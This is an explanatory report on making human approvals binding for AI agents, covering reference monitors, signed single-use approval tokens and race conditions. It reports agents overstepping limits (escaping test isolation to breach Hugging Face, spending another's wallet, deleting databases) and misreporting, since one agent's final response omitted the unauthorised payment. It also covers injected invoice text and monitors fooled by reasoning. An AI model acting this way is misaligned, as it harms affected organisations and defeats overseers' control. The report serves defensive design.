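# Enforcing execution gates: software, hardware and trusted-platform ways to make approvals binding

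## What an execution gate is and when an approval binds

An execution gate is a check that stops an action from taking effect until a stated condition holds, usually that a person has approved it. Such gates are much older than AI agents. For example, a bank may require a second signature before it wires a large sum, and a software firm may require a reviewer's sign-off before its release system deploys anything. The gated system is whatever the gate holds back, which can be a program, an AI agent, an employee or a whole organisation. The protected effect is the change in the world that must not happen without approval, such as money leaving an account. A bypass occurs when the protected effect happens without a valid approval, whether someone planned it or a retry script caused it by accident.

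An approval is binding only if the protected effect cannot occur without it and it permits only the action that the approver approved. It is easy to build an approval step that fails the first condition. For example, managers may click "approve" on a working screen for payments that would go out even if nobody clicked.

### One payment, from proposal to effect

Suppose a company has an AI agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and prepares the payment. The company requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. An invoice for $48,200 then arrives from a maker of machine parts.

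The agent writes a payment request with the payee, account number, amount, currency and invoice number. At this point the request is only data. A policy service, an ordinary program with no language model, compares the amount with the threshold and finds that the payment needs approval. The finance manager reads the request and approves it, which produces an approval token, a signed, short-lived record that permits this one payment. The payment service, which holds the company's bank credentials, checks the token against the request and sends the instruction to the bank. The bank then debits the account, which is the protected effect.

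In this chain, the policy service and the manager decide, while the payment service is the enforcement point, the component that releases or blocks the action. *Architecture and Builds*, a supplement to a network security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work the same way. A policy engine decides on a request, a policy administrator turns the decision into commands, and a policy enforcement point carries them out. One piece of software may do several of these jobs. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, which covers access rules based on attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances, has a single mechanism that makes and enforces the decision. Even then, the distinction between deciding and enforcing matters because a bypass happens at the point of release. If the payment service has another function that releases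 money without checking with the policy service, the payment can go out even though the policy service correctly denied it.

The enforcement point in NIST's network architecture is also too coarse for a payment gate. It opens, monitors and closes connections between users and resources. A gate that did only this would connect the agent to the payment service after one approval, and the agent could then send every later payment over the same connection without another approval.

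Before the gate can run, somebody has to turn the company's rule into code. NIST calls a rule in ordinary words a natural language policy and warns that such policies can be ambiguous and hard to encode. For example, "above $10,000" leaves open whether the figure includes tax, which exchange rate applies to an invoice in yen, and whether three payments of $9,000 to one supplier on one afternoon count as a single payment of $27,000. The gate will enforce whatever answers the programmer put in the code, even if nobody chose them deliberately.

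Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, formalize the sequence for AI agents as propose, decide, execute. The model can only choose from a finite set of action types, with typed parameters. A deterministic function σ then maps the action, its parameters and the context (who is asking, in which session, with what permissions) to either "allow" or "deny", and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into a real call. For the supplier payment, σ would return "allow" if the context holds a valid approval for these details and "deny" otherwise. According to their theorem, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action if σ is correct, contains no language model and must be passed by every action. This is close to true by definition, so the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions. Theirs is a position paper that proposes performance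 targets and reports no measurements.

### The reference monitor

Most of the conditions in that "if" are more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to share computers among users with different security clearances, and the danger was a hostile user with a legitimate account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. The system must always invoke the mechanism that implements the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

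Suppose the payment service checks every request that reaches it, but the treasury department still runs an older tool that uploads a file of payments to the bank each night. If the agent can add a line to that file, the $48,200 goes out with the batch without approval. Anderson holds that a program that runs with the check suspended is part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements itself. The company can give the upload tool the same scrutiny as the gate or remove the tool's access to the bank.

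Tampering can look innocent. Suppose the $10,000 threshold is in a settings file that the agent can edit because it also maintains the invoice system. An agent told to clear a backlog might raise the threshold to $100,000 and log the change as a fix. The gate would still run on every payment, but it would no longer stop those between $10,000 and $100,000.

The gate must be small enough for people to verify that it is right in every case. No one can do that with confidence if the check is a few lines deep inside a large accounting suite with plug-ins and import routines. For example, the comparison might ignore the currency column and pass an invoice for 9,500 pounds as a payment below 10,000 dollars. A company that pays mostly in dollars might not notice for years.

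Anderson's example of a machine that failed every requirement was the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not cover every reference. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. The same objection applies to a vendor's claim today that "the whole accounting platform is the gate".

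The concept explicitly assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that someone physically protects the equipment, and that the lines between user and machine are secure. A payment gate depends on the same assumptions. If a thief can log in as the finance manager, even a flawless monitor will release the thief's payments.

### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment and so discourages abuse. An approval step is a prescript. Discouraging abuse is a weaker aim than preventing it, but the paper also gives eight design principles that help prevent it, four of which matter most for a gate.

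Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Designers tend to forget recovery. If the payment service crashes and reprocesses its queue on restart, those payments must pass the check too. The principle also requires designers to be skeptical of reusing stored check results. If the manager approves a payment at nine but withdraws the approval at ten because the supplier says the invoice is a duplicate, a service that relies on the stored approval will still pay at eleven.

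Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses an action unless it finds grounds to permit it. A rule that only holds payments over 10,000 does the opposite. If the amount arrives as garbled text and the code turns it into an invalid number, the test "is this greater than 10,000?" comes out false in many programming languages, and the payment goes through. A rule that follows the principle releases a payment only if the amount is a valid number no greater than 10,000 or a valid approval is present. The same fault then blocks the payment, the supplier complains and somebody repairs the code. Saltzer and Schroeder give this reason for the principle, arguing that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which is noticed quickly, while a mistake in one that only excludes can pass unnoticed.

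If a gate or anything it depends on is unavailable, a gate that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open lets it pass. Failing closed protects the approval but makes payments late, so the company needs a plan for outages.

The principle of economy of mechanism is to keep the design as simple and small as possible, which fits Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the monitor. Ordinary use will not reveal improper access paths, because ordinary users do not look for them. People have to find these flaws by reading the code and examining the hardware, and they can do that thoroughly only when there is not much to inspect.

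Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. In the example, the manager can approve a payment but has no bank credentials, while the payment service has the credentials but cannot produce an approval. For very large sums, the company might add quorum approval, which requires at least k of n named approvers to agree. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute laws, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look but may be fine.

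### Four ways an approval fails to bind

An approval can fail to bind because there is another way to cause the protected effect, such as the nightly batch file, a copy of the bank password in an old log file, or a clerk at the bank who acts on emailed requests. It can also fail because someone alters the gate by editing its settings, deploying a new version of its code, or using an administrator's account to switch it off.

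A gate can be intact and sit on the only route to an action, yet still release the wrong action. Suppose the manager approves "invoice 7731, $48,200" and the payment service looks up the supplier's account number only at release. If someone changes the account number in between, the money goes to a different account even though her approval is genuine. The remedy is a canonical action, a single fixed representation of the payment and all its consequential details, including the account number. The gate can then compare exactly what she approved with what it is about to release.

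The remaining failure is a forged or reused approval. If the payment service only checks the request for a field marked "approved", the agent can fill in that field itself. The agent could also use a real approval twice, so that the supplier is paid twice and receives $96,400. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. An approval token must be at least as hard to forge. It must also expire after one use, so it carries a nonce, a unique value that lets the gate detect reuse.

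Closing all four gaps makes the approval binding, but the approval can still be a mistake. The finance manager may approve a fraudulent invoice because it looks like the forty legitimate ones before it, and the gate will then release the money as designed. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which means that forbidden actions do not happen, from overall safety, since a permitted action can still do harm. The agent adds to the risk because it prepares the request that the manager reads, and hidden text in an invoice may have influenced what the agent wrote.

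### What the gate rests on

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would let someone bypass the gate. "Trusted" here means that the company has to rely on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. In the example, it includes the payment service, the policy service, the code that verifies approvals, the operating systems and processors underneath, and whatever system installs updates on them. Bhattarai and Vu give a shorter list for their own design: a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels and checks information flows, the tool adapters and an audit log. Under the definition used here, the machine those components run on also belongs on the list.

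Bhattarai and Vu do not trust the language model to enforce the gate, because the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of an invoice all reach it in one stream. The markers that separate them are part of that stream, so an invoice can contain a convincing imitation of an order from the finance department. Training can make this trick work less often but cannot guarantee that it never works, and a second model that reviews the first has the same weakness if it reads the same text. Bhattarai and Vu support this argument with a proof sketch rather than a full proof, and they do not claim that every deployment will fall to such an attack. Their limited claim is enough to rule out the model as a gate, because a component that only usually obeys cannot make an approval binding.

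Several kinds of security hardware can shrink the trusted computing base or protect parts of it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. An HSM alone is not a gate, because it will sign a $48,200 instruction for any program allowed to call it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that holds keys and records what software a machine started. It can also restrict a key's use by policy, for instance to a machine that started the correct version of the payment service. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In remote attestation, hardware signs a statement about which software it is running, and a remote party such as the bank can check that statement before accepting an instruction.

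### From a prompt to a chip

The weakest kind of enforcement is an instruction in the agent's prompt to ask before paying more than $10,000, which works only as long as the model follows it. A check inside the agent's own program does not depend on the model following instructions, but anyone who can change the program, possibly including the agent, can change the check. A gate outside that program can be a credential broker, a service that holds the keys to the bank and uses them for the agent, which never receives them. The check can also sit at the target service, so that the bank itself refuses any large transfer that lacks a second authorisation, whichever route the request took. Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), or in a small device that the approver carries, prevents an intruder on the company's servers from copying the key and forging approvals elsewhere.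 A gate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to hold even against the administrator of the machine it runs on. Separate hardware, such as a physical switch that a person must turn, moves the check off any computer that the gated system can reach. If the gated party owns the machine, the check can sit in a tamper-resistant chip, which the owner should be unable to operate without an approval, even after opening up the hardware.

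## Deciding what the gate must withstand

Before choosing software or hardware for a gate, a company has to write down the protected effect, every route that leads to it, and who could take each route. Companies that choose a product first tend to list only the routes it covers.

### Working back from the bank account

The wording of the protected effect determines what goes on the list. If the company writes "the agent calls the payment function without approval", the list has one entry and omits the treasury department's nightly upload. A better wording is "more than $10,000 leaves a company account without a person's approval of that payee and that amount". It isn't limited to the agent or any particular program, so it also covers a clerk with a bank login.

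The company then works backwards from the effect. It asks its bank to list every kind of instruction that will debit the account, which may include the programming interface, uploaded files, the web portal, telephone orders and direct debits. For each kind, it asks who holds the credential, who can reset it, and who can change the data the instruction draws on. It stops when it reaches a person or device it has decided to rely on. The company can check the list against the past year's bank statements, because a debit that matches nothing on the list means the list is incomplete.

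For the payment agent, the list might start like this:

| Route | How money leaves without a valid approval | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank interface | A program with the bank credentials sends an instruction without going through the payment service | The agent, if it finds a copy of the credentials; a developer; the payment service's administrator |
| Bulk payment file | Someone adds a line before the nightly upload | The agent, if it can write to the folder; treasury staff; the file server's administrator |
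| Supplier's stored bank details | The manager approves a genuine invoice and the money goes to a substituted account | The agent; the clerk who keeps supplier records; a fraudster who writes to that clerk |
| The gate's own settings | Someone raises the threshold, adds an exemption or installs a changed version | Anyone who can edit the settings or release new code |
| The account that issues approvals | Someone logs in as the manager, resets her password or appoints another approver | A thief with her password; the login system's administrator |

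Changes to the supplier's bank details need their own approval, though they are easy to overlook because they move no money. Including the account number in the payment approval does not help if a false number was already in the record when the agent prepared the request. The manager would see the false number, and she probably does not know the real one by heart.

The gate's settings and the approving account need particular care, because whoever controls either one can also release every later payment. Approvers sometimes choose settings that let later actions through without review. In September 2026 Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a technology reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. The reviewer had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask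 him about each offer. Meta said it would make the permission prompt clearer. A finance manager who ticks "always allow this supplier" may be making the same mistake with larger sums.

### Why the weakest route sets the strength

Suppose a thief would have to spend $200,000 to break into the payment service, but could get a line into the bulk file with a $500 bribe. The cost of bypassing a gate is the cost of the cheapest route around it, so this thief can bypass the gate for $500. Spending more to protect the payment service would not raise that cost.

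One weak route also dominates the risk of accidents, even though nobody is choosing the easiest route. Suppose the bulk file has a 10 per cent chance each year of releasing an unapproved payment, and each of the other four routes has a 0.1 per cent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one such payment is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999⁴, or about 10.4 per cent. Making the four strong routes perfect would only lower the total to 10 per cent. Cutting the bulk file's chance to 1 per cent would lower it to about 1.4 per cent.

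Assessing each route separately can still miss dangerous combinations. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI warns that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into paths that are not apparent when people assess each weakness alone. Suppose a clerk at the payment company confirms every new account number by phoning the supplier on the number on file. If the agent may both correct phone numbers and propose new account numbers, a fraudster who controls the agent's input could have it change the phone number to one the fraudster will answer. So for every control on the list, the company should also ask what the control relies on and who can change that.

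### Six classes of gated party

The next decision is whom the gate has to stop. The table sorts gated parties by what they can reach, regardless of their intentions. With each successive row, the company can safely trust fewer things.

| Gated party | What it can reach | What the company may still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken agent | The tools and credentials that the company gave it | Any check in ordinary code that the agent cannot edit, even one inside its own program |
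| Agent misled by text it has read | The same tools, used as the writer of the text wishes | Checks that use structured fields and verified approvals; neither the agent's own account nor a second model that reads the same text |
| Agent that searches for another route | Also stray credentials, shared services and flaws in software | Checks and keys on separate systems, behind more than one independent barrier |
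| Insider with administrator rights | Settings, code, logs and user accounts on the systems she runs | Keys and checks that somebody else administers, such as the bank's own second authorisation |
| Operator of the host machine | The machine's memory, disk, clock and network | A processor area isolated by hardware (a TEE), an HSM outside the operator's control, the bank |
| Physical owner of the hardware | The chips themselves, with tools and plenty of time | Parties elsewhere, such as the bank; to a lesser degree, a chip built to resist opening |

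A mistaken agent is the easiest to stop, because it does not look for a way around a refusal. It can still do great damage where there is no check. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The security vendor Cyera searched for such cases in 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news item on the study, 344 of the reports concerned companies and 137 involved real damage, including 65 with deleted data. The agent nearly always had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask before running dangerous commands. These numbers are rough. The headline figure in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is 188 damaging cases without an attacker, which is hard to reconcile with 137. Cyera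 also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a product for guarding agents.

An agent misled by text has the same tools, but an outsider now chooses how it uses them. The text may come from another agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A false order in an invoice could mislead the payment agent in the same way, but not a payment service that accepts only valid approval tokens.

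An agent that searches for another route to its goal is not limited to the tools the company gave it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model had to deploy programs on a test version of the Ethereum payment network, but nobody had given it funds for the fees. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else's crypto wallet to deploy contracts*, the model checked 362 addresses, found one with enough test currency and paid from it without the owner's permission. The currency had no monetary value, but the model's final response did not mention the payment, and OpenAI found it only when reviewing past activity. An agent that cannot get a supplier payment approved before a deadline could similarly look for an old bank password.

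Blocked tasks seem to encourage this kind of search. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. A gate that refuses a payment should therefore tell the agent clearly that it may stop and report the payment as blocked.

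An insider with administrator rights can get past the gate without exploiting a software flaw, by making a routine settings change or resetting the finance manager's password. The company can still rely on controls she does not administer, so it matters that different people run the payment servers and manage the bank's list of authorised signatories. Agents can gain administrator rights too. By July 19, 2026, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so a company that fears a capable searching agent should also plan for an attacker with administrator rights.

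A cloud provider often operates the host machine. Its staff may have no login to the payment service, but they control the computer it runs on. They could copy the service's memory or restore yesterday's copy of the disk. Restoring the disk might undo the gate's record of used nonces, so that the payment service would accept the approval for the $48,200 again. Encrypting the disk does not prevent this, because the restored copy is genuine.

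The physical owner matters as an attacker when one party sets the rule and another has the machine. The payment company owns its servers and wrote its own rule, so this class of attacker hardly concerns it. The class would matter to a bank that put a signing device in the company's office and needed the device to refuse unapproved payments even if the company took it apart.

A company does not have to defend against all six. A medium-sized firm might plan for the three kinds of agent and the administrator, and decide to trust its cloud provider. It should write that decision down, because later readers may otherwise think the gate is stronger than it was meant to be.

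### What companies assumed about their boundaries in 2026

Several AI companies found out in 2026 that agents had crossed boundaries that staff had taken for granted. That July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, suffered a break-in that began in OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI ran these tests in isolated environments without direct internet access, so the agents got the software packages they needed from an internal service that many test environments shared. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and assumed that it would let packages in without letting the agents out.

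The agents used the shared service to exchange messages and to reach the internet, partly through previously unknown flaws. One of OpenAI's internal teams saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On-call staff investigated an alert on June 27 and advised that the test need not stop. Leaders handled a related security incident on July 5 but did not understand what the messages meant. Between July 11 and 13, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20.

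OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work and restricted the shared services that might lead outside. It has also added controls to keep a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. If on-call staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The payment company's closest parallel to the package service is the treasury department's upload tool. People need it for their jobs, so they do not think of it as a way out.

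Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The instructions told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open from the start, and neither company knew. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the access.

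The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the original scan had left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the incident in August and reported it in September. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. The most useful finding for anyone designing a gate is that new monitors that read a model's reasoning, when tried on the old transcripts, missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was a simulation. A finance manager who relies on the agent's explanation of a payment could be misled in the same way.

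In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks that the isolation be checked before every evaluation and that the keys to the model be kept outside the environment. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims about the environment that may be false. In its own tests, software now blocks escape attempts before they run and alerts a person.

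Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which worked their way around restrictions, from the models at Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. The difference matters for judging the models, but both cases belong on the route list as routes that somebody had wrongly marked as closed. A statement in a design document is poor evidence that a route is closed.

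These incidents do not show how often a payment agent would misbehave, because the models were taking hacking tests and the companies had deliberately switched off safeguards that their customers get. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Such a reduction would make bypasses rarer, but it would not make an approval binding.

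The delays are perhaps more worrying for a payment gate. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic's earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for even longer. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by October, most of them from May or June and identified or published months later. Money that left an account in May is unlikely to be recoverable in September, so a company cannot rely on later review instead of a gate.

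### Which actions deserve a gate

Each approval delays work, so the company has to choose which actions need one. It can decide by asking whether an action is reversible, how much harm it could do, and how often it happens.

An action is reversible if the company can undo it completely, without outside help, before the harm spreads. The agent can delete a draft payment, but the company needs another bank's help to recover a wire transfer, and the money may already have moved on. Backups make a deletion reversible only if the agent cannot delete them too. RIAMO describes an April 2026 case in which an agent erased a working database together with its backups. Small deals can also have irreversible parts. The keyboard's owner could perhaps have cancelled the $600 sale, but the buyer would still have known his address. Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions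 would have prevented most of its 344 company cases. This is a vendor's judgment after the fact, but it is consistent with the many damaging cases that involved deleted data.

The company should measure the size of harm by what an agent could do before anyone notices. An agent that sends $9,000 every ten minutes from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. makes 72 payments worth $648,000 in total, all below the threshold. A limit on the daily total would stop this without requiring anyone to approve small invoices.

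The frequency of approvals matters because an approver's attention is limited. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the approver would notice, L the loss the company could not recover, and c the cost of one approval. An approval is worth its cost when p × q × L is greater than c. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, the manager would catch half of those, and an approval costs $3 of her time. Requiring her approval for the $48,200 payment then prevents an expected loss of $24.10, compared with 45 cents for a $900 payment. The break-even point is $6,000. If she has to approve 400 payments a day, q will fall, and an approval may no longer be worth $3 even for large payments.

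This arithmetic suits honest mistakes better than fraud, since a thief can make p much larger for the payments that matter. It also understates losses that would ruin the company. When an action is both frequent and dangerous, it may be better to make it reversible, for instance by holding payments for a day so that anyone in finance can cancel them, or by moving deleted records to an archive the agent cannot empty.

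On this test, the payment agent can read invoices, match them to purchase orders and draft payments freely. Payments above $10,000 need approval, and smaller ones go out without it, up to a daily limit. Changes to a supplier's bank details, to the gate's settings and to the list of approvers also need approval, even though none of them moves money. These changes are rare enough that a person can review each one carefully.

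## Tying an approval to one exact action

The payment agent needs permission to use the payment service, and that permission covers every request it might send, including requests nobody has seen. When the finance manager approves invoice 7731, she agrees only to a single payment of $48,200 to one account. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a prototype gate for agents' actions and gives examples of how an action can differ from what was approved. Someone can alter a file after a reviewer has passed it, the target of an approved software deployment can change, or another program can obtain a copy of an unused authorisation. In all these cases the agent still has permission to use the tool.

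Wang wrote 73 test scenarios and adapted them to payments, mail, software deployment and storage, producing 1,360 requests that a gate should refuse. A permission check that looked only at the operation and the resource allowed 1,300 of them. Because Wang chose the scenarios, the proportion doesn't predict how many bad requests would get through in ordinary traffic, but it shows how much such a check can miss.

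Existing agent software often fails to tie an approval to one exact action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run a model and carry out its tool calls. They could measure how tightly eight of them tied an approval to an action. In four of those eight, the action could still change after approval, for example through the code that resumes a paused run, a script attached to the tool call, or the saved history from which the run continues.

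### Writing the payment down in one way

To compare the approved payment with the outgoing one, the company needs a canonical action. For invoice 7731, it would contain the account to debit, the supplier's number, the payee's name and account number, the currency, the amount, the invoice number, the payment date, and who pays the bank's fees.

The format has to be strict, because a program that compares text will treat "48200", "48,200.00" and "4.82e4" as different even though they are the same sum, and will refuse a genuine payment. The company can avoid this by storing the amount as a whole number of cents, 4820000, and fixing the field order and character encoding. Wang's prototype sorts the field names and rejects values that its format cannot represent faithfully, such as infinite numbers.

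Leaving out a field is more dangerous than formatting it inconsistently, because payments that differ only in that field then look identical. Without the currency, an approval for 48,200 dollars also fits 48,200 pounds. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every detail that could affect the outcome to have one fixed value before anyone decides. "Pay the supplier's current account" doesn't meet this requirement because a program will choose the account number later.

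A hash function such as SHA-256 then turns the canonical action into a digest, a short string that identifies it. The same payment always gives the same digest, and changing one digit of the account number gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different payments with the same SHA-256 digest. The digest can't be used to judge whether the payment is sensible.

### The approval token, field by field

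The manager approves the payment at 9:02, and the approval service issues this token:

| Field | Value for invoice 7731 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action digest | SHA-256 digest of the canonical payment | The approval fits another payee or amount |
| Approver | The finance manager's identifier | The gate cannot tell whether this person may approve $48,200 |
| Policy version | Payment policy 12 | An approval given under a withdrawn rule still works |
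| Expiry | 9:07 | Someone can use a forgotten approval months later |
| Nonce | A long random number | The gate cannot tell a second use from the first |
| Signature | The approval service's signature over all the other fields | The agent can write its own token or edit a real one |

*Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes a token with seven bound fields, including a digest of the call's arguments and an expiry time, and protects it with a keyed hash. Creating and checking a keyed hash require the same secret key, so a payment service that can check these tokens can also forge them. That would undo the separation between the service that holds the bank credentials and the person who approves. Wang avoids this problem by using a public-key signature, Ed25519. The approval service keeps the private key, and the payment service needs only the public one.

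*Approval Laundering* keeps the token on the server, which gives the agent less opportunity to copy or leak it. However, the pilot's script issues a token for any event it receives, without checking that a person has approved the action, so a valid signature on the token proves only that the script ran. The approval service must therefore receive the approver's answer directly, and the payment shown on her screen when she answers must match the canonical payment.

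The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a scheme for transactions by AI agents, uses similar tokens called mandates. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), they carry a signature, a binding to a key and an expiry time. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the final checkout mandate also contains a digest of the checkout, which the final payment mandate repeats. An approval to pay for one basket therefore does not match another. Each final mandate may authorise only one execution. The signature and expiry time cannot enforce that rule, because an exact copy of a mandate has the same ones, so the verifier has to keep a record of the mandates it has already accepted.

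### The gate's checks in order

A payment gate modelled on Wang's prototype would work like this:

1. The payment service assembles the exact instruction it will send to the bank, prevents further changes to it, and computes the digest from it.
2. It opens a database transaction that makes other workers wait before they can use an approval.
3. It verifies the token's signature with a public key from its own settings. A key that arrives with the token is worthless, because a forger can supply one too.
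4. It compares the digest it computed with the digest in the token.
5. It looks up whether this approver may approve this amount and whether the policy version is still current.
6. It reads the clock and checks the expiry time.
7. It checks that nobody has used the nonce and that the payment fits within any spending limit.
8. It marks the nonce as used, adds the amount to the day's total and writes a receipt, then commits these changes together.
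9. After the commit succeeds, it sends the instruction to the bank.

If a value is missing or unreadable at any point, the service refuses the payment. The order of the steps also matters. Wang's prototype at first read the clock before waiting for its turn at the database, so a pass could expire in the queue and still be accepted. A test that delayed the queue exposed the fault, and he fixed it and repeated his experiments.

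Suppose at 9:03 someone changes the last four digits of the payee's account number from 4417 to 9082. The token is intact, so its signature verifies. The manager has the authority to approve, the policy is current, the token has four minutes left and the nonce is unused. Only the digest comparison fails, because the payment service computed its digest from the new account number. An attacker could write the new digest into the token, but then the signature would fail. Sending the old digest with the new instruction would not help either, because the service would ignore it and compute its own.

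Wu and colleagues work through the same attack with a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Changing the recipient from Alice to Bob gives the transfer a new identity, and their gate blocks it. Harmless changes also require a new approval. In one of Wang's examples, an approval for a refund of 40 does not cover a refund of 30. If the machine-parts supplier offers a late discount, the manager has to approve the invoice again.

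Comparing digests is necessary but far from sufficient. Of Wang's 1,360 bad requests, 1,200 passed a check that looked only for an identical action, because it ignored problems such as expiry and reuse. His full set of checks let none through. Removing only the action comparison let 140 through, and removing only the checks that the approval's facts were still current let 240 through. Wang wrote both the requests and the expected answers, so these figures measure only how well the program meets his own specification.

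### Between the check and the payment

The gap from time of check to time of use is the interval between checking a fact and acting on it. An agent can lengthen this gap because the model may reason for some time between the two tool calls. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes fusing the check and the action into a single tool, which removes the pause between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that on a benchmark of 66 tasks, fused tools, rewritten prompts and a monitor together cut the share of runs with a flaw caused by this gap from 12 to 8 per cent. That reduction is useful for an agent's everyday work but much too small to make an approval binding.

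In a payment gate, the outgoing instruction might change after the digest comparison, for example if a later formatting program looks up the account number again and inserts whatever it finds. The payment service has to send exactly the instruction it checked. Pollishetty and Cargill propose a design in which the approver's phone signs the digest of a call and a gateway, which the agent cannot reach, executes only its stored copy of that call. In their 27,108 scripted trials, substitution and replay succeeded every time when the approval was not bound to the action, and their defence stopped both.

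The gate's own records can also change between check and use. Suppose two workers receive the same token at the same moment. Each looks up the nonce, finds it unused, marks it as used and pays, so the company pays the supplier twice. Looking up the nonce and marking it must therefore be one indivisible step.

Spending limits need the same protection. Suppose the company allows $100,000 of approved payments a day and has already paid $40,000. Two different valid tokens, each for $48,200, arrive at the same time. Each worker calculates that its payment would bring the total to $88,200, which is within the limit, but the two payments together bring it to $136,400.

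The receipt records which token released which payment. If the gate crashes after marking the nonce but before writing the receipt, the approval is used up and there is no record of what it was used for. If the gate writes the receipt first and crashes before marking the nonce, the release is recorded but the token still works. An atomic transaction avoids all these cases because the database makes either all of its changes or none, and other workers never see a partial update.

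Wang tested this by racing eight separate processes that shared one database, running each race once. When all eight presented the same pass, only one succeeded. When they presented eight different passes against a limit of three, only three succeeded.

### What a valid token leaves open

Wang states what a successful check proves as a conditional proposition. Let P be the pass and a the action, and let the gate check them at time t. Let w be the state of the world at that time and s the state of the gate's records just before it uses up the pass. D is the decision that a complete fresh review would reach. Then:

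Admit(P, a, t) ⇒ D(a, w, s) = execute

If the gate lets the payment through, a full review at that moment would have let it through as well, but the gate may refuse payments that a reviewer would allow. This guarantee depends on several conditions. The original approval must be sound and the signature genuine. The pass must cover every fact the approval depended on, and those facts must still be true. The software must report the outgoing action accurately and send exactly that action. The remaining checks must be correct, and the gate must record the use of the pass in one durable transaction.

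The proof is short because the conditions already include most of the conclusion, as in Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about denied actions. The proposition is more useful as a list of conditions to try to break. Wang says that his prototype does not ensure that the facts are still true.

Suppose the company runs payment services in London and Singapore, each with its own database. If a copy of the token reaches both, each service finds the nonce unused and commits its transaction correctly, and the company pays twice. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce only identifies a token, and that single use requires one authoritative record of whether the token has been used. The company can keep that record in London, but then Singapore cannot release approved payments when the connection fails. Or it can add a field to the token naming the only gate allowed to accept it, with careful rules for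 moving tokens between gates.

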